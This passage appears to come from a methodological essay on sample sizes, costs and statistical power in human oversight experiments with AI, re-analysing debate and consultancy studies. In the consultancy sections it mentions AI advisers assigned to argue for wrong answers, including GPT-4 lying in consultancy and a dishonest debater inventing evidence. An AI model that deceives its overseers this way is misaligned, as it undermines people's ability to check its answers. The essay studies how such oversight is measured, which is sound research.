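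Narayanan had an AI judge rate the same summaries and compared its scores with those of each panel. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The AI judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The same AI judge would therefore look fairly good to someone who saw only the comparison with experts, but useless to someone who saw only the comparison with crowdworkers.

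Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings had almost nothing in common with the experts', and they didn't reliably distinguish between the 16 systems. Differences between systems explained about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Hiring 50 crowdworkers instead of five would have made the average more stable, but if the added workers rated the same way, the average still wouldn't have shown which system was best.

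Expertise may not have caused the difference, because the two panels followed different procedures. The experts rated the summaries twice and could see one another's first scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated them once, anonymously. In the first round, the experts agreed with one another slightly less than the crowdworkers did (0.41 against 0.49 on a standard measure of agreement). In the second round, the experts' score rose to 0.71. Crowdworkers given the same chance to reconsider might have done better too.

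SummEval also has no answer key, so Narayanan can show that the two panels aren't interchangeable but not which one is right. SummEval is only one dataset, and the quality of a summary is partly a matter of taste. Still, the result is a good reason not to accept agreement among cheap raters as evidence that they can do an expert's job. Before replacing experts, researchers should have both groups rate some of the same items under the same procedure.

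### Judge, debater or answer key

Many oversight experiments don't need expert judges, and using them in sandwiching would defeat its purpose. Researchers need expert judges when they want to know whether specialists can supervise AI in their own field, or when no simple answer key captures what makes the work good.

In software, for example, the SWE-bench Verified benchmark uses automated tests to check AI models' solutions to real programming problems. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of the projects involved to review solutions that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. Besides checking whether the code worked, as the tests did, the maintainers had to decide whether it belonged in their project.

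Expert debaters are useful when the arguments require knowledge that a person can't pick up quickly. Michael and colleagues could use university debaters because anyone can learn a short story by reading it, but half an hour of reading won't prepare someone to argue about surgery. AI debaters may have the necessary knowledge, but researchers might still want human experts to come up with misleading arguments that current models don't produce.

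Every experiment with objectively scored answers needs an answer key, though the experts have to produce it only once. Suppose a study uses 100 questions and collects 300 judgments, and experts cost $150 an hour:

| Expert's job | Assumed time | Cost of first study | Cost of repeating it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Judge | 20 minutes per judgment | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Two live debaters | 54 minutes of writing per judgment | $40,500 | $40,500 |
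| Answer key | Two experts, 30 minutes each per question | $15,000 | $0 |

The debaters' writing time comes from the estimate for Michael and colleagues' human debates, and preparation would cost extra. The answer key costs $50 per judgment in the first study. If researchers reuse the questions in four more studies of the same size, the average falls to $10.

A fixed answer key is less useful when the AI writes something new each time. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on realistic professional tasks, reports that experts took over an hour on average for each comparison between pieces of work. At $100 an hour, each comparison would cost more than $100. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

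Shah and colleagues reused expert work even on open-ended answers. Their clinicians wrote a list of weighted criteria for each medical case, and an AI model applied the lists to new notes. The clinicians spent 919 hours on the lists, worth $91,900 at $100 an hour. Shah and colleagues report a cost of $29.50 per accepted list, but they used only 1,646 of the 3,108 accepted lists, so each list they used cost about $56. The model used these lists to score 57,610 notes from seven versions of an AI system. The clinicians' work therefore cost about $1.60 per note, the price of about one minute of a clinician's time.

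Researchers who reuse an answer key also reuse its mistakes. OpenAI found that some coding tests were designed to check for one particular solution and could reject others that worked. Before reusing a key, researchers could ask another expert to check a random 20 of its 100 questions, which would cost $1,500 at half an hour per question and $150 an hour.

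## How many judgments does a study need?

To detect an improvement from 75% to 80% accuracy, a study needs about 1,090 independent judgments under each condition. An improvement from 75% to 95% takes only about 47. Both figures assume 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance, and both come from a short formula:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of judgments under each condition, and p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies under the two conditions.

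The 1.960 comes from the significance threshold. In a two-sided test, which can detect harm as well as improvement, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. (The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth.) If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the result below the threshold half the time, so power would be only 50%. The true difference has to be 0.842 standard errors larger than that for 80% power, or 1.282 standard errors larger for 90% power.

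The terms in square brackets measure how unpredictable single judgments are. A judge who is right half the time contributes 0.25, one who is right 75% of the time contributes 0.1875, and one who is right 95% of the time contributes 0.0475. The size of the difference matters much more. The formula divides by its square, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

For 75% and 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size calculations, uses a slightly longer version of the formula, which gives 1,094 for this comparison, 250 for 75% against 85%, and 49 for 75% against 95%. The results of the two versions differ too little to matter for a budget.

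The table shows what the judgments would cost for both conditions together. Khan and colleagues paid a little over $5 per judgment for judging alone. If a specialist charges $150 an hour, a judgment costs $50 if it takes 20 minutes and $150 if it takes an hour.

| True accuracies | Judgments per condition | Total at $5 each | Total at $50 each | Total at $150 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% and 78% | 3,130 | $31,300 | $313,000 | $939,000 |
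| 75% and 80% | 1,090 | $10,900 | $109,000 | $327,000 |
| 75% and 85% | 250 | $2,500 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| 75% and 90% | 97 | $970 | $9,700 | $29,100 |
| 75% and 95% | 47 | $470 | $4,700 | $14,100 |

With $25,000, researchers can detect a 10-point improvement if they pay $50 per judgment, or one of just over 3 points if they pay $5.

Some studies need more judgments than the table shows. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, economics and psychology, sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. Using this threshold replaces 1.960 with 2.807 and raises every figure in the table by about 70%. Researchers may also want to know whether a procedure helps more on one kind of question than on another, for example more when the AI is wrong than when it is right. If half the judgments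 concern each kind, detecting a 5-point difference between the two benefits takes four times as many judgments as detecting a 5-point benefit overall.

### Several judgments from one judge

The table assumes that every judgment comes from a different person and is about a different question. In practice, each judge answers several questions, and one person's answers tend to be similarly accurate because some judges are careful and others guess.

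Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a judge's answers are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each judge is either always right or always wrong. When each judge works under one condition and makes m judgments, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 judgments per judge and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% then takes about 2,130 judgments per condition instead of 1,090. At $5 each, the total for both conditions rises from $10,900 to $21,300. Having the same judges work under both conditions can avoid much of this increase.

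Even a correlation of 0.05 implies real differences between judges. If judges are right 75% of the time on average, their individual accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so it would not be unusual for one judge to be right 65% of the time and another 85%.

The design effect is familiar from trials that assign whole schools or clinics to a treatment. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) discusses an Australian trial that measured physical activity in 40 students at each of 30 schools. If ρ was 0.05, the 1,200 students provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

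Oversight studies rarely report ρ, but the second study by Recchia and colleagues allows a rough estimate. If all participants had been equally able, chance alone would have given their scores on the 48 questions a standard deviation of around 6 points. Among the ten people who worked without AI, the standard deviation was 12 points, which implies a ρ of about 0.05, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate. The 106 people who saw an AI model's answer to each question were in two groups, with standard deviations of only 4 and 6 points, so ρ was close to zero.

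The AI may have made the judges more alike. They all saw the same AI answers, and judges who follow the same advice get the same questions right and wrong. This reduces the differences between judges, but it makes their judgments on the same question more similar.

A study also needs a minimum number of judges, because with too few, no number of judgments is enough. A formula in Copas and Hooper implies that this minimum is the number of independent judgments required multiplied by ρ. To distinguish 75% from 80% with ρ = 0.05, a study needs 1,091 × 0.05, or 55 judges per condition. With 54, it can't reach 80% power however many questions each judge answers. With 60, each judge would have to answer about 190 questions. Copas and Hooper also warn that having few clusters (here, judges) makes the groups more likely to differ by chance and invalidates some common methods of analysis.

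### Why more judges can't replace missing questions

If every judge accepted the AI's answer, a thousand judges would give the same verdict on a question as one. To learn how often accepting the answer leads to a wrong verdict, researchers need more questions.

Real judges are more independent than that, but judgments can still vary more between questions than between judges. Recchia and colleagues estimated how much people's confidence in the right answer varied across questions and across participants. On a log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants, so the variance (the standard deviation squared) was almost nine times as large between questions as between participants.

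If both conditions use the same questions, differences in difficulty largely cancel out. But a procedure can help on some questions and do harm on others. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 5 points on average across all questions of a certain kind, with a standard deviation of 20 points between questions. If researchers pick 20 questions at random, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of 20/√20, or about 4.5 points, so they could easily get a set on which debate doesn't help on average, or one on which it raises accuracy by 10 points.

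More judges would make the estimate of the benefit on those 20 questions more precise, but they wouldn't make the questions more representative. Even with unlimited judges, the study would have only about 20% power to detect the 5-point average benefit. To reach 80% power, it would need at least 7.85 × 20² / 5², or 126 questions.

Whether a study needs to allow for its choice of questions depends on what the researchers want to claim. NIST's *New Report*, from the US government's standards institute, distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of the second need wider confidence intervals, because a different set of questions would have given a different result. The same applies when people answer the questions. A finding about 20 particular questions about surgery needs no such allowance, but few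 readers would care about only those 20. For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that researchers who repeat a psychology experiment use a new set of stimuli, and often a larger one.

It is usually better to spread a fixed number of judgments over more questions than to collect several judgments on each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with one rating per document to studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents. The studies with more documents ranked the systems more consistently.

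But if the supply of questions is fixed, more judges may be the only way to gain power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated studies in which three people rated each of 100 texts, a common design. Even when ratings varied little, these studies were underpowered to detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and would have needed ten or more ratings per text. More raters also help when people legitimately disagree. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for one dataset, DICES, rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items. Oversight experiments with an answer key measure accuracy rather than the range of opinion, so they should rarely need that many judges per question.

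When judgments share both judges and questions, both kinds of clustering add to the design effect. Suppose each judge answers 20 questions with ρ = 0.05, and five judges answer each question with a correlation of 0.2 between their answers. If the two conditions have different questions, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.2, or 2.75. The study then needs about 3,000 judgments per condition instead of 1,090.

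### How many judgments to buy from each judge

Asking each judge many questions spreads the cost of training over more judgments. But judgments from the same judge tend to be correlated, so a given number of judgments provides more information when it comes from more judges. The best number of questions per judge depends on C, the cost of recruiting and training a judge, and c, the cost of each judgment.

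A judge who makes m judgments costs C + cm, and provides as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent judgments. Dividing the cost by the information gives the price of the equivalent of one independent judgment:

price = (C + cm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Only two parts of this price depend on m once it is multiplied out. One is C(1 − ρ)/m, which falls as more judgments share the cost of training. The other is cρm, which rises because each further judgment from the same person adds less information. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal:

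m = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If C = $70, c = $10 and ρ = 0.05, then m = √(7 × 19), or about 11.5, so researchers should buy 11 or 12 judgments from each judge. The next table uses the same prices to show the cost of detecting an improvement from 75% to 80%, ignoring clustering by question.

| Judgments per judge | Judges per condition | Judgments per condition | Total cost, both conditions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
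| 1 | 1,091 | 1,091 | $174,600 |
| 5 | 262 | 1,310 | $62,900 |
| 12 | 141 | 1,692 | $53,600 |
| 20 | 107 | 2,140 | $57,800 |
| 50 | 76 | 3,800 | $86,600 |
| 100 | 65 | 6,500 | $139,100 |

Someone who multiplied 2,180 independent judgments by $10 would have budgeted $21,800, well under half of the lowest figure in the table.

The exact number of judgments per judge isn't critical. A study that collects 20 from each judge costs only 8% more than one that collects 12, and a study that collects five costs 17% more. Researchers can therefore choose a number that suits the length of a session or the supply of questions. They should avoid extremes, such as training someone for an hour to answer one question, or hiring a handful of people to answer hundreds each.

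A wrong guess about ρ affects the total budget more than it affects the choice of m. If ρ is really 0.1, the best m is about eight, and a study with 12 judgments per judge wastes only 4%. But it needs 191 judges per condition instead of 141, which raises the cost from $53,600 to $72,600. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* deals with this uncertainty by planning for the largest plausible value of ρ. This costs more, but it protects the study's power if judges differ more than expected.

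The formula could have changed the design of the first study by Recchia and colleagues. By the earlier estimates, each participant's tutorial and tests cost about £10 and each judgment about £2. The researchers asked each person four questions, but if ρ was 0.05, the best number was around ten. Asking eight would then have given the same precision for about 15% less money, provided that people didn't tire.

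The formula also works for questions if each condition uses different ones. C then becomes the cost of writing and checking a question, and ρ the correlation between judgments of the same question. If a question costs $150 and ρ is 0.2, researchers should buy three or four judgments per question at $50 each, or about 11 at $5 each. The more a question costs, the more judgments researchers should collect on it, so free questions from a public dataset are a reason to collect only one judgment on each.

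### Checking a published power calculation

Recchia and colleagues expected to have 85% power to detect a small effect (d = 0.2) with 192 participants. Cohen's d is a difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so its equivalent in percentage points depends on how much the scores vary.

If someone has a 75% chance of answering each of the four questions correctly, chance alone gives their score a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 4), or about 22 percentage points. An effect of d = 0.2 is then about 4 points. The study compared participants with the model's accuracy of 75%, so it was designed to detect whether they reached about 79%.

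For a comparison with a fixed benchmark, the required number of participants is the squared sum of the z-values for significance and power, divided by the square of the effect size d. With d = 0.2, a two-sided test with 85% power needs (1.960 + 1.036)² / 0.2², or about 224 people. The published figure of 192 gives it about 79% power. A one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, replaces 1.960 with 1.645 and needs about 180 people, so 192 is enough.

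The choice of a two-sided test mattered because the participants did worse than the model. They got 71% right, significantly below 75% (p = 0.007). A one-sided test for improvement could not have shown that this decline was significant.

The study was much less sensitive to differences between its two procedures. Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the model, and the other half did not. With 96 people in each group, the smallest difference the study had 80% power to detect was almost 9 points, or d = 0.4. Participants who read the arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others. Based on the published confidence intervals, showing the arguments could plausibly have lowered accuracy by up to 2 points or raised it by up to 10. The researchers found no significant overall benefit, but they could easily have missed a 5-point benefit.

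In their second study, with 48 questions per person, the scores had standard deviations of 4 to 6 percentage points, so d = 0.2 would be about 1 point. For a single judgment at 75% accuracy, it would be almost 9 points. A "small effect" in one study can be nine times as large as in another, so a power calculation for an oversight experiment should also state the effect in percentage points.

Recchia and colleagues did this for the second study. They simulated the experiment and estimated that 106 participants would give them 90% power to detect an improvement of 4 questions out of 48, or about 8 points. By the standard formula, that implies a standard deviation of about 13 points in the scores. The real scores varied less than half as much, so the study could detect a difference of about 3 points on those 48 questions, and around 20 people would have been enough to detect 8 points. The extra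 participants made the result more informative, since accuracies of 73% with the research guidance and 74% without it make a worthwhile benefit on these questions unlikely. The guidance could still help on other questions, which adding participants doesn't test.

### When the money fixes the sample

Researchers often know their budget before they know what effect to expect. They can then turn the calculation around and find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference the study would detect with a chosen power. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tested whether emotional stories change AI models' decisions, gives a convenient approximation. For 80% power, it is:

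minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

Here p̄ is the average of the two accuracies, and n is again the number of independent judgments per condition. If the judgments are clustered, n is the number collected per condition divided by the design effect.

It's easy to put the wrong n into this formula. For its full set of 14,618 decisions, *The Paradox of Robustness* reports a minimum detectable effect of 2.2 points in one place and 1.6 in another. The formula gives 2.2 if 14,618 is the total for both conditions, and 1.6 if it is the number in each.

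Suppose researchers have $10,000 for independent judgments, and judges are right 75% of the time without the new procedure. At $5 per judgment, they can afford 1,000 per condition and detect an improvement of about 5 points. At $50, they can afford 100 per condition and detect about 15 points. At $150, they can afford 33 per condition and detect about 23 points, so the procedure would have to make judges almost perfect. If the researchers would be pleased with a 10-point improvement, only the $5 study is worth running, because after a nonsignificant result from either of the others, they still wouldn't know whether the procedure worked.

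*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this reverse calculation for any test whose size is already fixed, with some margin because the variation may be larger than a pilot suggests. Stating the result before collecting data also prevents the common misreading that "no significant difference" means the two procedures are equally good.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) shows how often this misreading could occur. Lee studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two AI models and choose the better one. To detect with 90% power that people prefer one model, a study needs about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the preferred model's share of the votes minus 50%. If 56% prefer it, the study needs about 730 judgments, but Lee treats 500 as the upper end of a typical Arena budget. Among the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgments, six had a δ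 of 0.10 or less, and three of those needed more than about 500 judgments.

Lee argues that researchers should report the smallest margin they could have detected (the minimum detectable effect), and should call such comparisons underpowered rather than treat them as evidence that the models are equal. This is good advice, but they should report a confidence interval too. The minimum detectable effect describes what the study could be expected to find, while the interval shows which differences remain plausible given the results. A nonsignificant result with an interval from −1 to +2 points is strong evidence against a large benefit, whatever the minimum detectable effect was.

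Small samples also need different confidence intervals. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated AI evaluations with 15 to 100 items to test which methods are reliable. For a single accuracy, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which stays reasonable near 0% and 100%. If 16 of 20 judgments are correct, the interval runs from 58% to 92%. If all 20 are correct, it runs from 84% to 100%, whereas the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width.

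Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for samples smaller than 100. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the study's own results and measures how much they vary. If all 20 judgments in a study are correct, every new sample will also contain only correct judgments, so the estimated uncertainty will be zero. In a demonstration with eight prompts for an AI model and 20 test items, one common bootstrap method produced "95%" intervals that contained the true difference between two prompts only 88% of the time.

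Better methods can't make up for too little data. The recommended intervals identified the worst of the eight prompts as worse than another in 3% of trials with 20 items and in 97% with 80. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. These recommendations for comparing two conditions apply only when both use the same items, and Arawjo has not yet validated intervals for separate groups of judges.

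*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether AI models treat groups of people fairly, builds these limits into its design. Its test items are pairs of prompts, and it calculates minimum detectable effects in advance, including a design effect for pairs built from the same template. Because 30 pairs could reveal only flagrant bias in which requests a model refuses, the protocol increased the number to 50. It tests hypotheses only on results pooled across subject areas. For a single area with 30 to 40 pairs, it reports an interval without a significance test, and its software labels anything below 25 pairs "insufficient sample".

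## Which findings have rested on too little data?

The first positive result for debate on a realistic task would have missed statistical significance if one verdict had been different. Michael and colleagues reported that judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a single adviser. The p-value for the difference was 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

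The counts can be worked out from the breakdown of the judges' mistakes, where every percentage is a multiple of 1/24 for debates and 1/25 for consultancies, rounded. Judges must therefore have got 24 debates and 25 consultancies wrong, and the other 130 debates and 71 consultancies right. The standard test for comparing two proportions then gives p = 0.043, in line with the published figure. The table shows what happens if a single verdict changes.

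| Correct in debates | Correct in consultancies | Gap | p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 130 of 154 | 71 of 96 | 10.5 points | 0.043 |
| 129 of 154 | 71 of 96 | 9.8 points | 0.059 |
| 130 of 154 | 72 of 96 | 9.4 points | 0.066 |

These counts are a reconstruction, but anyone can check them against the debates that Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released in *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*. The check would be worthwhile because a table in the original paper's appendix lists 155 human debates instead of 154. If the extra debate ended in a wrong verdict, including it would raise p to 0.056. A common variant of the test, which corrects for counts being whole numbers, gives 0.063 without any change to the data.

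A changed verdict would have moved the result across the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but the evidence for debate is almost as strong at p = 0.059 as at p = 0.043. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0 to about 21 points in debate's favour, so debate might have made almost no difference or prevented most of the judges' mistakes.

Michael and colleagues knew that their judgments weren't independent, so they fitted a second model that allowed some judges to be better than others. The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy remained significant (p = 0.0487). In that model, a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time with debate and 75% with consultancy. Verdicts about the same story varied about as much as verdicts about different stories, so clustering by story was probably a minor problem.

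There were only 19 judges, though, and their accuracy varied a lot. Two of them got all 36 of their debates right, which was almost a quarter of the debates, while the others averaged 80%. With so few judges, hiring two different students could have changed the result noticeably, although leaving out the best judges after seeing their scores would bias the result against debate.

Timing is harder to correct for. The researchers collected debates from February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and people joined and left in between. By the time regular feedback sessions began, the participants had plenty of practice with debates but were still learning how to handle consultants. Some of debate's lead may have come from that practice. Collecting more judgments on the same schedule would have narrowed the confidence interval but left the difference in practice.

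### Why barely significant results tend to be too large

If debate really raises accuracy from 74% to 84%, Michael and colleagues' experiment, with 154 debates and 96 consultancies, had about a 49% chance of finding a significant difference. A repeat of the same size would have the same chance. To raise that chance to 80%, they would have needed about 257 judgments under each procedure, or about twice as many in total.

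Low power also means that significant results are usually exaggerated. At this sample size, an observed gap must be about 10 points or more to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, the result is significant only when chance adds another 5 or 6. The table estimates the results of repeating the experiment many times, assuming a true accuracy of 74% in consultancy.

| True benefit of debate | Power | Average benefit among significant results | Exaggeration |
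|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 points | 8% | 13.5 points | 4.5 times |
| 5 points | 15% | 13.6 points | 2.7 times |
| 10 points | 49% | 14.4 points | 1.4 times |
| 15 points | 86% | 16.4 points | 1.1 times |

When an experiment has too little data, only a large observed gap reaches statistical significance. A significant result therefore looks much the same whether the true benefit is 3 points or 10.

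The exaggeration comes from this selection. The average estimate across all the repeats, significant or not, would be about right. Michael and colleagues also published a comparison that found no benefit, so there is no reason to think they would have hidden a smaller gap. But significant results attract more attention, and a researcher planning a follow-up will naturally start from the published 10 points. If the true benefit is 5 points, a follow-up with 257 judgments per procedure has only 27% power. It would need about 1,125 per procedure to reach 80%, so it's safer to plan for a benefit well below the first published estimate.

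### The same comparison with other judges

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy again, with 21 different judges and with AI models as the debaters and consultants. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, the same 10-point gap at higher accuracy.

The final test contained 953 judgments and covered two versions of each procedure: a static one, in which the judge only read a finished transcript, and an interactive one, in which the judge could also question the models. If the judgments were split evenly, each of the four combinations had about 240. That would give 84% power to detect a 10-point gap between two combinations, assuming the judgments were independent.

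Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). The interactive result is as fragile as the one from Michael and colleagues. With about 240 judgments per procedure, one changed verdict would have raised p to around 0.06. The static result is much stronger, and it matters more that two teams with different judges found similar gaps. Roughly pooling the two 10-point results gives a benefit of about 10 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 16, though accounting for clustering would probably widen the interval somewhat.

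So the advantage of debate over ordinary consultancy is unlikely to be a fluke of one small sample. But both teams took their questions from the science fiction stories in QuALITY, and both let debaters support their claims with verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell. Repeating the result on the same kind of task doesn't show that debate works in medicine or software.

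### When "no difference" means too few judgments

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and consultant. Judges were right about equally often, in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 points worse with debate to 10 points better, and an experiment of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 10-point benefit. The result is compatible with debate helping about as much with AI debaters as it did with human ones, and also with it doing considerable harm.

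This makes it less surprising that Khan and colleagues later found a benefit with AI debaters. They used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and picked its most persuasive arguments, which may have made debate work better. The earlier experiment may also have missed a real benefit. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

There is too little data to conclude that debate works with human debaters but not with GPT-4. Debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy was significant only with human debaters, but showing that the advantage depends on the type of debater requires testing the difference directly. The advantage was about 13 points larger with human debaters, with an uncertainty of 16 points either way. Michael and colleagues also suggest that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets more accurate and consultancy gets less accurate. Accuracy was 6 points higher in human debates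 than in AI debates, and 6 points lower in human consultancies than in AI ones, but neither difference was significant on its own. Khan and colleagues provide better evidence for the pattern, at least with AI judges, because they compared many debaters and consultants of different strengths.

A more surprising result depends on even fewer sessions. Judges did better when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87% correct) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so badly that judges could tell, which is plausible. But if the 76 consultancies split evenly into 38 of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

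Khan and colleagues were surprised to find that judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read the transcript. With about 240 judgments in each version, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 6 points either way. Letting judges ask questions could therefore raise accuracy by 5 points without showing up in this experiment, though it probably doesn't raise it by 10.

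Carro and colleagues' evidence that debate also helps on related questions is not statistically significant either. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a corrected p-value of 1.0. All their questions concerned just ten scientific and technological discoveries, so a different ten might have given a different result.

### Two null results, only one of them from a small sample

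The two experiments by Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from short written debates, but the two-turn experiment had few judges. The researchers selected 16 people, and the degrees of freedom in the main analysis imply that it included 13 of them. Each side presented an argument and then a counterargument, and judges could also look at the story for a few minutes. They could abstain, and a wrong answer reduced their bonus.

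After both rounds, judges were right on 72.2% of questions and wrong on 20.7% when they saw the arguments. When they saw only the quotations that went with the arguments, they were right on 74.8% and wrong on 17.5%. With a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure, the figures were 64.7% and 13.3% with the arguments, and 66.7% and 13.7% with only the quotations. None of these differences was significant.

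The size of the benefit the experiment could have missed depends on how much the arguments' effect varied from judge to judge. Assuming a standard deviation of 8 points, 13 judges would give 80% power only for an average effect of about 7 points. The results lean slightly against the arguments, but they can't rule out a small benefit.

The single-turn experiment was much larger. Parrish and colleagues had 194 judges and about 4,400 judgments in each of three conditions. Judges had 90 seconds with the story alone, with the story and quotations, or with the story, quotations and arguments. The researchers divided the questions into three groups according to how they had chosen the wrong answer:

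| Why the wrong answer looked tempting | Story only | Plus quotations | Plus quotations and arguments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hurried and careful readers both found it so | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Only hurried readers found it so | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Only careful readers found it so | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every group, quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points. With this many judgments, the uncertainty in the overall effect of the arguments is about 2 points either way, or 4 if clustering quadruples the variance. These results rule out a 10-point benefit from the arguments in this design and make even a small one unlikely, so having too few judges does not explain the lack of a benefit.

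The reason lies in the task. The two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the other's mistakes. About a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them. Most judges finished before their 90 seconds were up, and changing the limit to 60 or 120 seconds in an earlier round had made little difference.

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why their experiment turned out differently. First, their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked another round in which the opponent could expose the lie. Second, their judges could ask questions. Third, their judges couldn't look at the story, whereas a judge who can skim it for 90 seconds may learn more from that than from the arguments.

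The experiments also differed in what they compared. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared two advocates with one. Debate can easily be better than a single adviser who lies half the time and still add nothing to a good set of quotations. Michael and colleagues never showed judges both sides' quotations without the debaters' arguments, so their experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the arguing. If much of it came from the quotations, a researcher could get the same benefit more cheaply.

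### Four participants and an AI assistant

Bowman and colleagues analysed the work of only four people on each of two tasks, with 100 questions per condition, but sampling error is not the main weakness of their result. Participants who could question an AI assistant averaged 75.4% on MMLU, a set of specialised exam questions, and 76.8% on QuALITY with a five-minute limit.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---:|---:|
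| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI model, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the AI model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |

The model did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a second model picked the most promising attempt. People with the assistant still scored about 10 points higher.

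Four people answered each question. In the worst case, all four would always be right or wrong together, and the 400 assisted judgments on each task would count as only 100 independent ones. The interval would then extend about 8 points either way, still less than the 10-point lead. The participants also agreed unusually well, and each scored above 71% on both tasks. Allowing for differences between both questions and people would bring the lower end of the interval close to zero. But the lead was similar on two tasks with different people, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 86% for the weighted vote is less certain, with an interval from 78% to 91%, because it is the score of one committee on 100 questions.

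The choice of participants is a bigger concern. Bowman and colleagues excluded two high scorers, one per task. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages from 57% to about 63% on MMLU and from 49% to about 57% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out made it harder to observe cases where the assistant doesn't help.

It is also unclear how the participants gained their extra 10 points. They might have cross-examined the assistant and caught its mistakes, which is what oversight requires. Or they might have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the others. If a person is right on 57% of questions, the assistant is right on 66%, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them is right on 85%. Someone only moderately good at knowing when to defer could therefore reach 75% without evaluating any arguments.

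Recchia and colleagues conclude that participants' existing knowledge may explain some of the gain on MMLU. In the original MMLU data, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one (p = 0.013). They were also less likely to be right when they sent more than one message. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset from Bowman's team, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 messages.

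The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. People ask more about questions they find difficult, and they get more of those wrong, even if asking helps. The reanalysis also treated about 400 judgments in each dataset as independent, though very few people made them, so the published p-values are probably too small. The second dataset makes chance a less likely explanation, but it can't show whether the pattern comes from deference or difficulty.

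On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages whether they were right or wrong. They couldn't have known the plots of obscure stories in advance, yet they beat the model by as much as they did on MMLU. But they had the text, and many asked the assistant for a quotation and then looked it up. Judges can check answers this way only when they have a source to check against.

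### Would debate beat an adviser who is free to choose?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy can be artificially weak when the adviser is assigned an answer it wouldn't endorse. Open consultancy is a better comparison because the adviser picks its own answer.

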